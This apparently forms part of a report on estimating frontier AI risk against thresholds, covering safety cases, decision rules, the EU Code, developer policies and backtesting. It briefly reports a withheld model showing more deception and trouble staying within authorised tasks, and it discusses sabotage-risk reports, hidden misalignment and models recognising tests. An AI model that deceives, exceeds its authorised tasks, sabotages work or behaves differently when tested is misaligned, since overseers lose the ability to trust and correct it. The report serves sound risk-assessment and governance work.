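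The *belief* in a claim is the total weight of the evidence that implies it, which is 0.6 here. The *plausibility* is the total weight of the evidence that does not contradict it, which is 1. So the report supports a probability between 60% and 100%.

Now suppose a benchmark result suggests that the capability is absent, and the analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that the benchmark is reliable. Dempster's rule combines independent sources by multiplying their weights:

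| Red team | Benchmark | Weight | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Reliable | 0.3 | Contradiction |
| Reliable | Unreliable | 0.3 | Present |
| Unreliable | Reliable | 0.2 | Absent |
| Unreliable | Unreliable | 0.2 | Unknown |

The two sources cannot both be right, so the rule discards the weight assigned to their contradiction and divides the other weights by their total, 0.7. This gives the capability a belief of 0.43 and a plausibility of 0.71, which means the evidence supports a probability between 43% and 71%. The width of that range measures how much remains unknown.

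Discarding contradictions can give absurd results when sources conflict strongly, as the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh pointed out in 1979. In a version of his example, one assessor is 99% sure that a risk is low, another is 99% sure that it is high, and both give the remaining 1% to medium. Medium is the only level that neither assessor ruled out, so Dempster's rule gives it a probability of 100%, although both thought it very unlikely. Logarithmic pooling of expert opinions has the same weakness.

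Defenders of the rule reply that the problem comes from treating both assessors as perfectly reliable. If each has a 10% chance of being unreliable, the combined weights become 47% for low, 47% for high, 1% for medium and 5% unassigned, which reflects the disagreement fairly. But the analyst has to choose the 10% figure, and the rule still requires the sources to be independent.

No published assessment of an AI risk threshold appears to use probability boxes or Dempster–Shafer theory. Both come from other fields and have only been proposed for this use. Researchers have adapted simpler ranges for AI. For example, Wisakanto and colleagues use order-of-magnitude bands, and Murray and colleagues use simulated distributions.

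### Safety cases

A safety case combines evidence in an argument instead of a calculation. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes a standard definition, under which a safety case must provide "a compelling, comprehensible and valid case that a system is safe" for a given use in a given setting. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. Murray and colleagues explain that a risk model traces events in causal order, while a safety case is organized by the steps of an argument and can include a risk estimate as evidence.

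Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, sketched a case for cyberattacks. The writers came from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the British institute now called the AI Security Institute. They chose an "inability" argument, which tries to show that a model could not cause the harm even without safeguards. For ordinary kinds of attack, it runs as follows:

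1. Deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
2. The model does not make attackers much more capable. For example, a person without technical skills could not use it to attack critical infrastructure as effectively as an apprentice in cybersecurity.
3. The model does no better than an apprentice on exercises in finding and exploiting software flaws.
4. Test results support the third claim.

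Each step depends on an assumption that needs its own support. The step from the third claim to the second assumes that the exercises resemble real attacks. The template also covers only the easiest ways to cause harm, on the reasoning that a model that fails at those is unlikely to succeed at harder ones. The template lists doubts, called "defeaters", beside the claims they threaten.

Developers cannot test for kinds of attack that nobody has thought of. The template relies on detecting such attacks after release, revising the safety case and taking the model offline if necessary. This would not work for a model that anyone can download, because users would keep their copies.

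Goemans and colleagues stated the top claim without a number because they thought that connecting test results to a numerical threshold would suggest more rigour than anyone could achieve. The reader must therefore judge what "unacceptable" means.

The template suits weak models better than strong ones. It would be hard to use for OpenAI's Astra, for example, because OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached the company's highest cyber threshold. For such models, a developer would have to argue that safeguards prevent harm or that the model will reliably behave well. Goemans and colleagues chose an inability argument because it was simpler and better understood than these alternatives.

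### How confidence falls as claims accumulate

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to measure how much confidence a reader should have in part of this template, using a method Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). Reviewers first check that the argument is logically sound and look for reasons to doubt it. They then assign probabilities to the most basic claims and work upwards to the top claim.

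If a claim requires ten sub-claims to be true, and each has a 99% chance of being true, independence gives

0.99¹⁰ = 90.4%

Reviewers can avoid assuming independence by adding up the chances that each sub-claim is false. If each of the ten sub-claims has a 1% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is at most 10%, so confidence in the whole is at least 90%. This bound holds without independence, although Barrett and colleagues describe the sum as assuming it. If all ten sub-claims would fail for the same reason, such as a single faulty test, confidence could be as high as 99%. Shared causes of failure therefore raise confidence when every claim must hold, although they weaken the support that several pieces of evidence give to one claim.

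Barrett and colleagues applied both methods to the template's plan for new kinds of attack. The plan allows one day to detect an attack, five days to revise the safety case and one day to take the model offline. This small part of the case has seven elements: three claims about meeting those time limits, three assumptions that link the evidence to the claims, and one assumption that links the claims to the overall seven-day limit. Multiplying illustrative probabilities between 60% and 90% gave 17%. The doubts added up to more than 100%, so the lower bound was zero.

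To reach 95% confidence overall, we would need about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven elements. A full safety case has many more elements. With 100, we would need about 99.95% confidence in each, far more than anyone could justify for a claim about how future criminals will behave.

Confidence in an argument also limits how low a risk it can support. Suppose a safety case concludes that the yearly probability of a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000, and reviewers are 95% confident in the argument. If the argument is wrong, they think the probability could be 1 in 100. The combined probability is

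0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0006

or about 1 in 1,700. Most of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. With a threshold of 1 in 5,000, the reviewers would need about 99% confidence in the argument before the combined risk fell below the threshold.

The calculation can also make a thorough safety case look weaker than a careless one, because every extra claim with any doubt lowers the total. Bloomfield and Rushby allow reviewers to raise the total by hand to correct for this, but the correction is subjective. They consider the numbers more useful for comparing versions of an argument than for measuring absolute confidence, and Barrett and colleagues agree.

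A developer can increase confidence in a claim by supporting it with different arguments. Suppose two arguments each justify 90% confidence, and either would be enough to support the claim alone. If their flaws are independent, confidence rises to 99%. If both depend on the same test, it may stay at 90%. The developer can also include a probability in the claim itself, such as "the chance of more than $1 billion in cyber damage is at most 1%". They may be able to defend this with more confidence than the claim that there is no risk.

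Barrett and colleagues also considered more flexible methods, including Bayesian networks and Dempster–Shafer theory, which could represent alternative arguments and separate ignorance from disbelief. They warned that earlier research had found problems with how people used both methods to measure confidence in safety arguments.

### Working through the doubts

Because the totals are unreliable, the search for doubts may be more useful than the final figure. Barrett and colleagues recommend that outsiders try to find flaws in the case, since a developer's own staff may want it to succeed. They propose ranking the remaining doubts, once reviewers have dealt with those that threaten the logic of the argument, by

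(probability that the doubt is justified + confidence gained by refuting it) / effort

with each quantity on a scale from 0 to 1. In their example, the doubt that monitors would notice a new kind of attack within a day scores (0.75 + 0.08)/0.6, or 1.38. The doubt that managers under commercial pressure would actually take the model offline scores (0.65 + 0.03)/0.8, or 0.85. The reviewers would investigate the monitoring first.

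This formula adds the first two quantities instead of multiplying them, so a likely doubt can rank high even if it would barely affect the conclusion. Reviewers can weight each quantity separately, and Barrett and colleagues advise checking how much the ranking depends on the weights.

A simpler measure counts how many of the listed doubts the developer has resolved. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) calls this a Baconian probability, although it is not a probability in the usual sense. The cyber template lists eight doubts, so resolving six would give a score of "6 out of 8". This measure avoids false precision, but it gives a trivial doubt the same weight as a fatal one and leaves out doubts that nobody has raised.

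Some doubts are hard to address with any of these methods. Assurance 2.0 requires reviewers to assess the risk from each doubt that remains, including doubt about whether monitors will detect new kinds of attack. Barrett and colleagues point out that reviewers cannot easily estimate how likely or harmful an attack would be when nobody yet knows what it would look like.

### What developers do now

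In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The company described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

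According to Bu Shuqing's Chinese news report on the guidelines, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone from outside the training team must look for flaws in the case and separately assess the risk in a dissenting report. The training team must respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any of them can veto the training run. Auditors must have enough access to check the argument, and a newly discovered flaw that could invalidate it must trigger a plan to pause the affected runs.

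If four reviewers are satisfied and one is not, an average of their judgments might still support going ahead, but under a veto the most doubtful reviewer decides. A veto protects against the group's enthusiasm for a project only if at least one reviewer is willing to resist it.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts that safety cases can yet restrain developers. He argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Reviewers would have to rely on unprincipled judgements under great pressure to let development continue. He also objects to schemes that only block dangerous deployments, because a company can create risks before it releases anything. OpenAI's guidelines partly address this objection by covering training, but a dissenting report and a veto do not provide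 a compelling case that a model is safe.

### Several risk models side by side

Analysts can also build several risk models with different structures or assumptions and compare their results. Participants in the workshop held by Jackson and colleagues largely expected the field to need several models rather than one best model. They noted that different decisions may need different models. A threshold, for example, may call for cautious, upper-bound estimates.

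Bayesian model averaging combines the results with weights that depend on how well each risk model has predicted events. The weight of a risk model is proportional to

prior weight × probability that it gave to what happened

Suppose one risk model predicts an average of two serious AI-assisted attacks a year and another predicts six. Analysts give the two models equal weight at first. Five attacks then occur in a year. This was about 4.5 times as likely under the second model as under the first, so the second model's weight rises from 50% to 82%. If the yearly chance of a billion-dollar attack is 0.1% under the first model and 1% under the second, the weighted average rises from 0.55% to 0.83%.

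This works well in weather forecasting, where analysts can compare predictions with the weather every day. Jackson and colleagues note that it produces well-calibrated forecasts and narrower ranges than the raw results of a group of models. There is no such record for AI catastrophes. In the example, counting ordinary attacks shows which model better predicts ordinary attacks, but not which is right about billion-dollar ones. The weights also add up to 100% even if every model is wrong.

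Agreement between risk models is reassuring when the models use different data and assumptions. If three models all use one survey that missed two thirds of attackers, their estimates may be close together and all be too low by a factor of three. Before relying on agreement, analysts should list what the models share, including benchmarks, experts and assumptions about defences.

When risk models give different estimates, analysts can swap assumptions between them to find which assumption accounts for most of the difference. Suppose one model estimates $160 million a year in damage and another estimates $1.6 billion. If using the second model's number of attackers in the first model raises its estimate to $1.2 billion, the number of attackers accounts for most of the difference. More evidence on that number would then help more than another test of the AI model.

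The workshop paper adds that the same safeguard may be best under different risk models, even when their damage estimates differ widely. The next table gives an invented example in which one safeguard would halve the damage from ransomware and another would halve the damage from fraud.

| Risk model | Ransomware damage | Fraud damage | Total | Saved by ransomware safeguard | Saved by fraud safeguard |
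|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $120 million | $40 million | $160 million | $60 million | $20 million |
| B | $1.2 billion | $400 million | $1.6 billion | $600 million | $200 million |
| C | $400 million | $1.2 billion | $1.6 billion | $200 million | $600 million |

The ransomware safeguard ranks first under both model A and model B, although their estimates of total damage differ tenfold. Model C has the same total as model B, but a different safeguard ranks first because a different crime accounts for more of the damage. A ranking is therefore reliable only if it holds across risk models that differ in how they divide the damage between crimes as well as in its total. Even a reliable ranking does not show whether the risk is acceptable. With a threshold of $1 billion a year, the ransomware safeguard would leave the risk at $100 million under model A and exactly $1 billion under model B.

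## When the estimate is uncertain, has the threshold been crossed?

Suppose a developer will accept at most a 1% chance per year that its model contributes to a particular catastrophe. Its analysts' mean estimate of the risk is 0.5% per year, with a 95% interval that extends to 3%. The model passes if the developer compares the mean with the threshold, but fails if it uses the upper end of the interval.

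### The average or the upper bound

Raman and colleagues describe both rules for studies of uplift. A developer can check that either the average uplift or the whole confidence interval is below the threshold. If the interval overlaps the threshold, they advise collecting a larger sample to find out which side the true effect is on.

The laboratory trial with 153 novices shows how much the choice between the estimate and its upper limit can matter. If the threshold had been a doubling of the novices' success rate, the observed ratio of 0.79 would have been below it and the upper limit of 2.62 above it. To bring the upper limit below 2, the researchers would have needed about 250 people if the ratio had stayed at 0.79, and nearly 500 if both groups had done equally well. Researchers can't narrow the range by enlarging a sample when it is wide because experts disagree about how many criminals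 would attempt an attack.

The argument for using the average is that it determines the expected harm. If the catastrophe would kill 10,000 people, an average annual risk of 0.5% means 50 expected deaths a year, however unsure the analysts are. A government that judged every hazard by the upper bound of its estimated risk would spend the most on the least-studied hazards. But the average of a skewed distribution depends heavily on its highest values, which analysts usually know least about.

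An upper-bound rule makes the developer responsible for reducing the uncertainty, because better evidence narrows the interval. But the rule may block almost every new model, because for very rare catastrophes the upper bound can stay above the threshold whatever the test results.

### Weighing the cost of each mistake

A third rule compares the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let q be the probability that the risk is above the threshold, M the cost of releasing a model that is above it, and F the cost of holding back a model that is below it. Holding back is better when

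q × M > (1 − q) × F, or q > F / (F + M)

If missing a crossing is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should hold the model back once q, the probability that it has crossed the threshold, exceeds 5%.

The average and the upper bound are not enough to calculate q. The next table shows two sets of beliefs that have the same average and upper bound but lead to different decisions.

| | Analyst A | Analyst B |
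|---|---|---|
| Possible yearly risks | 10% chance of 3%, 90% chance of about 0.22% | 4% chance of 3%, 96% chance of about 0.4% |
| Average | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Upper end of the 95% interval | 3% | 3% |
| Probability of exceeding the 1% threshold | 10% | 4% |
| Decision by the average | Release | Release |
| Decision by the upper bound | Hold back | Hold back |
| Decision by cost, at 19 to 1 | Hold back | Release |

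An upper-bound rule also implies how much worse a missed crossing is than a false alarm. A 95% Bayesian interval leaves a 2.5% chance that the true value lies above it, so the rule holds a model back when q exceeds 2.5%. That makes sense if a missed crossing is 39 times as bad as a false alarm. With a 90% interval, the ratio is 19 to 1. Choosing the width of the interval is therefore a judgement about the relative harm of the two mistakes.

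The cost rule doesn't account for how far the true risk is above the threshold, because M is the same whether the gap is small or large. If analyst A's worst case were 8% instead of 3%, the average would double to 1%, but q would still be 10%. A developer can avoid this problem by estimating the harm at each level of risk, but that requires even more numbers that nobody has measured.

The developer can also take a less drastic step than holding the model back, such as adding extra safeguards. Suppose these would prevent the harm and cost a tenth as much as a false alarm that delays the release. They would then be worth adding once q exceeded about 0.5%. If they worked only some of the time, q would have to be higher to justify them.

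Raman and colleagues suggest restricting use where uncertainty is high. A regulator could keep a model out of areas such as healthcare or lending before the risk reaches a critical level, because nobody can estimate the risk well. A model with a small risk of leaking private data may be unsuitable for health or voter records but acceptable elsewhere. This approach works better against errors and discrimination than against deliberate misuse, since criminals will ignore rules about where a model may be used.

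### Safety margins and early warnings

A developer can also allow for uncertainty in advance by acting at a risk level below the one it considers intolerable. If past estimates have been up to three times too low, a developer with a 1% threshold could act at about 0.33%. The average estimate of 0.5% would then be high enough for the developer to act.

Raman and colleagues recommend acting when a model causes a "substantial" increase in risk, which leaves some room before the risk becomes "severe". They want a wider margin for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, because a developer can't withdraw them. They suggest a threshold for these models about halfway to the ability of a human expert. They also argue that some thresholds should ignore safeguards, because in early 2025 users could bypass or remove nearly all of them.

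Safety margins can multiply without anyone noticing. If the testers, the risk modellers and the managers each apply a safety factor of three, the combined margin is 27 and the 1% threshold is in effect about 0.04%. It is clearer to estimate the risk as accurately as possible and apply one stated margin at the end.

A fixed margin can also allow for improvements in the model between tests, but it is only useful if someone can measure how far the model is from the threshold. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for a sixfold buffer in "effective compute", which counts both the computing power used in training and improvements in algorithms. The company removed the requirement in October 2024. According to its policy updates page (Anthropic, 2026), it had found that its tests in one area were not designed to establish the buffer, and that its methods could not predict one with confidence.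 It relied on rough predictions instead and judged the risk minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale.

Early-warning levels are easier to use because the actions they trigger are less demanding. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" below its capability thresholds, and in 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the capability threshold. An alert might lead to more frequent testing and work on safeguards. A false alarm wastes only some staff time, so the alert can reasonably go off when crossing the capability threshold is still unlikely.

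### When another test is worth the delay

More testing is worthwhile only if the result could change the decision and the delay would do less harm than the mistakes the testing would prevent. Analyst A estimates a 10% chance that the model exceeds the threshold. If a false alarm counts as a loss of 1 and a missed crossing as a loss of 19, holding the model back has an expected loss of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and releasing it has an expected loss of 0.1 × 19 = 1.9. Without more evidence, the developer should hold it back.

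Suppose a further test would detect 90% of models above the threshold and wrongly flag 10% of those below it. If the result is reassuring, the chance of a crossing falls to 1.2%, and the developer can release the model. If the test flags the model, the chance rises to 50%, and the developer holds it back. The expected cost is now

0.1 × 0.1 × 19 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.28

The test reduces the loss by 0.62, which is more than half the loss from a false alarm. If a false alarm means keeping a safe model from users for six months, the test is worth a delay of up to about four months.

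A weaker test might be useless. If it detected only 60% of models above the threshold and wrongly flagged 40% of those below it, a reassuring result would still leave a 7% chance that the model had crossed the threshold, so the developer would hold the model back whatever the result was.

### What the EU's Code of Practice requires

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) turns several of these ideas into commitments. Independent experts led the drafting, and the Commission released the Code that July as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter applies to the most advanced models, and the research centre CSET calls the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure them.

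Developers that sign the chapter agree to estimate the probability and severity of each "systemic risk", including large-scale cyberattacks and loss of control over an AI system. They can express the estimate in numbers, ranges or words. A score such as "moderate" or a matrix that combines "unlikely" with "high impact" is enough.

Developers also have to define levels of risk, called tiers, before they judge whether a risk is acceptable. The tiers must be measurable and refer to the model's capabilities, though developers may add risk estimates or how the model tends to behave. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached, so a developer can't wait for a dangerous ability to appear before deciding how to respond.

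Developers must include a safety margin when they apply these criteria. It has to reflect three kinds of uncertainty:

- the model may become more capable after the assessment
- the tests may have failed to bring out its full ability
- people may get around the safeguards

If the risk is not acceptable, the developer has to add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it, and then assess the risk again.

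The Code requires only an "appropriate" margin, although the law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes this as a duty to quantify it. The Code gives no figure for the margin and sets no maximum acceptable probability. If the average estimate is 0.5% and the threshold is 1%, a developer could release the model with a margin of 1.5 but not with a margin of three, and would have to justify either choice. Koessler and colleagues found that regulators in other industries very rarely set risk thresholds in words alone.

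Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code in 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta declined to sign. Companies that do not sign must still show that they comply with the AI Act, which gave the Commission power to fine providers of general-purpose models from August 2026. California's SB 53, by contrast, does not require developers to conclude that the risk is acceptable.

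### Precautionary decisions by developers

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, called ASL-3. These included filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons, and stronger protection against theft of the model. Anthropic had ruled out that earlier models had crossed the capability threshold that required these safeguards. It said it could no longer rule this out for Opus 4, although it had not concluded that the model had crossed the threshold.

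The decision followed from a rule that put the burden of proof on Anthropic. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the policy had required "an affirmative case" since October 2024 that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. If the company could not make that case, it had to act as if the model had crossed the threshold.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and complete tasks for users. It classified the system as "High" for biological and chemical risk and turned on the matching safeguards. OpenAI defined High as the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It said it had no definitive evidence that the system could do this and described the classification as precautionary.

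Neither company published a probability that its model had crossed the threshold. "Cannot rule out" could mean 1% or 40%. Either figure would justify safeguards if their burden were small compared with the harm. Both companies still released their products.

Withholding a model is a more expensive precaution. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model had shown more deception and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. OpenAI had evidence of bad behaviour in this case, whereas the decisions in 2025 were based on a lack of reassuring evidence. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

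A precaution also has to work as announced. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports Anthropic's disclosure that the filters it introduced in May 2025 did not run on contractors' conversations until April 2026. For those eleven months, the risk was therefore higher than an assessment that assumed full coverage would have estimated.

### How much precaution is reasonable

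The main argument for precaution is that some mistakes are irreversible. A company can release a delayed model later, but it cannot recall downloaded weights or undo an epidemic. Testing also tends to underestimate what a model can do, since users often find abilities that testers missed. Raman and colleagues therefore prefer "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety when data are scarce.

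The drawback of precaution is that most of the models held back may be safe. If a developer holds back 20 models that each have a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold, on average 19 will be below it. People lose whatever those models would have done for medicine, science or ordinary work. Some of the lost benefits are to safety, since a model that finds software flaws for attackers can also find them for the people who fix them. Strict filters may also block legitimate questions from biologists.

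This disagreement is partly about how the harm from too little caution compares with the harm from too much, and partly about what a developer can do besides releasing a model or withholding it. Giving vetted researchers access while keeping filters on for everyone else preserves much of the benefit, and Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards include such exemptions. This is harder with open-weight models because users can remove the safeguards. The case for caution is therefore strongest just before a developer publishes the weights of a model it has not been able to assess well.

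### How Anthropic decides now

Anthropic's current policy, in force since July 2026, relies less on fixed rules. Every three to six months, the company must publish a Risk Report describing its models' abilities, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and explaining whether the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision.

The policy keeps capability thresholds, but some require considerable judgement, including one for AI that automates AI research. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and it is plausible that automated research caused much of the increase. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if training normally became nine times more effective each year, it would have to become 81 times more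 effective in one year. The standard of proof for the cause is low, but the doubling is a demanding condition. In July the company clarified that steady progress would not count, even if progress would have been much slower without AI, and acknowledged that the threshold had been difficult to define.

In February 2026 Anthropic had already said it was increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence that a model had crossed an earlier version of this threshold. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not, but admitted that the assessment was more subjective than it would have liked. It also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, similar to the one its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold. Publishing the report limited the damage if the judgement was wrong.

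Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, shows how the company weighs its evidence. One of its central claims is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely", which means that its models probably do not have harmful aims that show up widely in their behaviour and that nobody has noticed. Four lines of evidence support this:

| Evidence | How likely hidden misalignment is, on this evidence |
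|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely |
| Experience with training processes designed to produce misalignment | Somewhat unlikely |
| The processes used to train the current models | Somewhat unlikely |
| Tests of the models' behaviour and aims | Unlikely |

The conclusion is stronger than any of the four grades. That is reasonable if the lines of evidence are at least partly independent, but less so if one mistake, such as failing to notice that models recognise tests, could affect several of them. The report lists test awareness among its limitations.

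Another claim is that catastrophic harm from such misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Suppose one reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1% and "somewhat likely" to mean 70%. The chance of misalignment that nobody stops is then 0.3%. Another reader who takes the phrases to mean 5% and 55% gets 2.25%. If the threshold is 1%, the two readers would reach opposite conclusions from the same claims.

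Anthropic's overall rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings rose from "very low" in February to "low" in August. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) links the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. According to a report carried by Webull, Anthropic thought its arguments would probably still support "very low", but chose the more cautious rating because it was less certain. This resembles an upper-bound rule expressed in words. The higher rating did not lead to a general slowdown, although Anthropic said it had no plans to release an internal model it called Model 2.

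The severity of the harm also makes "low" hard to interpret without a probability. Anthropic's policy uses "catastrophic risk" to mean the most extreme outcomes, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, which differs from SB 53's definition. Many people would consider even a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of such an outcome too high.

Outside reviewers have not always accepted the company's ratings. METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report on Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", although it considered several of the supporting claims weak. METR's confidence depended partly on the model having been in public use for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence that no developer has when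 deciding whether to release a model.

In April, Anthropic judged the risk from Claude Mythos Preview to be very low, but reported errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not consider the errors a significant safety risk for that model, but wrote that the same standard of rigour would not be enough for more capable models.

OpenAI's published cyber tiers contain no probabilities either, and the outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro graded its evidence only in words. Developers have applied rules that resemble an upper bound or a safety margin, but without numbers, outsiders cannot check how high the risk would have had to be to change a decision.

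### Should a developer count only the risk it adds?

Anthropic's earlier policy committed the company to keeping the absolute risk from its models acceptable, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment in February 2026. The company now assesses both the absolute risk and the marginal risk, which is the risk its systems add beyond what other developers' systems pose anyway.

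Marginal risk measures how much a company's decision to release a model would change the risk. If criminals can already get the same help from a model that anyone can download, withholding a new one protects few people and deprives others of its benefits. The difference in risk between two models can also be easier to estimate than the total risk.

Anthropic also argues that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic's February report includes a section on the benefits of the company operating as a frontier AI developer. These benefits may be real, but a company has an obvious interest in overestimating them, and its competitors can make the same argument about themselves.

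Raman and colleagues, like Jackson and colleagues, object that total risk can keep rising through small steps. If the total is 0.3% a year and every release raises it by a tenth, no single step seems large, but the 13th release takes the total above 1%. Raman and colleagues call it "a slippery slope" when a developer of open-weight models compares each release with the previous one, because users keep all the earlier models. A company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, so a mistake with one of those need not become a permanent part of the baseline.

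The problem can arise even without growth. Suppose five companies offer equally capable models that together create a 2% yearly risk, and if one company withdrew its model, criminals would switch to another. Each company can truthfully say that its model adds almost nothing. But if all five withdrew their models, the 2% risk would disappear. The marginal risks add up to nearly zero because they leave out the effect of the companies acting together.

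If each new model is compared only with other recent models, it may appear to add little risk. A fixed baseline partly solves this problem. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline for biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of a suitable comparison. But as a fixed baseline ages, it becomes a poorer guide to what withholding one more model would change.

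Anthropic has added some procedural checks. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company, must approve the Risk Report. The company must also explain how its rivals compare and what it has done to raise awareness and encourage regulation. It promises to state openly when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the total risk. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomed the decision to cover both absolute and marginal risk.

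The policy also commits Anthropic to delaying a highly capable model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether either applies. In 2025, the company added safeguards because it was uncertain about a model's abilities. Under these commitments, however, it can continue when it is uncertain about competitors, although it says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

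Critics disagree about whether this is an improvement. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argued that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, judged it better, on balance, to be honest about constraints than to retain commitments the company would not follow, but worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

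Marginal risk and total risk are both useful measures. Marginal risk helps to predict what one release will change, but it cannot show whether total risk has crossed a threshold, and no single company controls the total. Anthropic accepts this point and says its recommendations for the industry would probably work best if third parties could decide which developers must justify the safety of their systems and whether their arguments are good enough.

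## Can the risk estimates be checked before the harm happens?

Anyone judging a developer's safety argument needs a way to check its risk estimate. Analysts usually check a risk model by comparing its predictions with what later happened. They can compare a flood model's predictions with flood records, for example. This is harder for AI risk models because they are meant to help prevent the events that would test them. Jackson and colleagues point out that these models have no comparable record, because the catastrophes they describe have not happened and there are few documented near misses.

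Years without a catastrophe are weak evidence about whether a risk estimate is right. Suppose one model puts the yearly chance of an AI-assisted epidemic at 1% and another puts it at 0.1%. A decade without one is 90% likely under the first model and 99% likely under the second, so it lowers the odds in favour of the first by only about 9%. Murray and colleagues note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years at least sets an upper limit on that risk, but the limit is loose. Ten years without an event are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a yearly chance as high as 26%, and it would take about 3,000 years without an event to show that the chance is below 1 in 1,000.

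Safeguards make it harder to judge a risk estimate by what happens later. If a developer adds them because its estimate was high, and no attack follows, the safeguards may have worked or the estimate may have been too high. Releasing the same AI model without safeguards would help show which, but it would be reckless if the estimate was right. Analysts therefore have to check the parts of a risk model that they can test safely.

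### Comparing one parameter with a trial

Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing a risk model's estimates with the results of uplift trials before adding those results to the model. Once analysts have used a trial to set a parameter, they can't also use it to test that parameter. Murray and colleagues hope to register predictions for cyber uplift studies in advance, and expect this to be the least noisy real-world check available to them.

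A risk model that used the forecasters' prediction for novices with AI would have overstated the novices' success rate about fivefold compared with the results of the 153-person laboratory trial, at least for the AI models and conditions in that trial.

A trial like this tests only one parameter in the risk estimate. It provides no evidence about how many people want to cause an epidemic, or whether the authorities would stop them. Correcting one parameter can even make the total less accurate. If experts had set the success rate five times too high and the number of attackers five times too low, the two errors would cancel out, and correcting only the success rate would make the total five times too low.

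### Backtesting on ordinary cybercrime

Backtesting means giving a model only the data available at some past date and comparing its predictions with what happened next. Ordinary cybercrime happens often enough to make this possible. Peters and Eian (2026), in *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events*, used 12 weeks of data on 110,924 machines in 23 organisations that the Norwegian security company Mnemonic monitors. They repeatedly trained a model on all the data up to a given week and had it predict which machines would be involved in a security incident the following week.

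The model ranked the machines well by risk. Given one machine that had an incident and one that did not, it gave the first a higher probability about 90% of the time. Its probabilities were also well calibrated, meaning events given a 1% chance happened about 1% of the time. Both measures are necessary, because a model that gave every machine the average probability would be well calibrated but could not identify the machines at risk. The tested model's accuracy of more than 99.8% is weak evidence that it predicts well, because only 0.134% of the weekly records involved an incident, and always predicting "no incident" would have been right 99.87% of the time.

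Peters and Eian predicted how often incidents happen, not how much they cost. Even a long record of ordinary attacks contains little information about the largest losses. Suppose the share of successful attacks that cost more than $1 billion is either 1 in 5,000 or 1 in 500. The chance of seeing no such loss in 100 successful attacks would be 98% in the first case and 82% in the second, so that record would hardly help to tell the two apart.

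Testing a prediction about AI's effect is harder still. Participants in the workshop held by Jackson and colleagues warned that estimates of damage vary widely between sources. Murray and colleagues add that AI models and attackers' methods are changing at the same time, so it is hard to attribute a trend to a particular level of AI ability. They advise recording the best open-weight and closed models available at each date.

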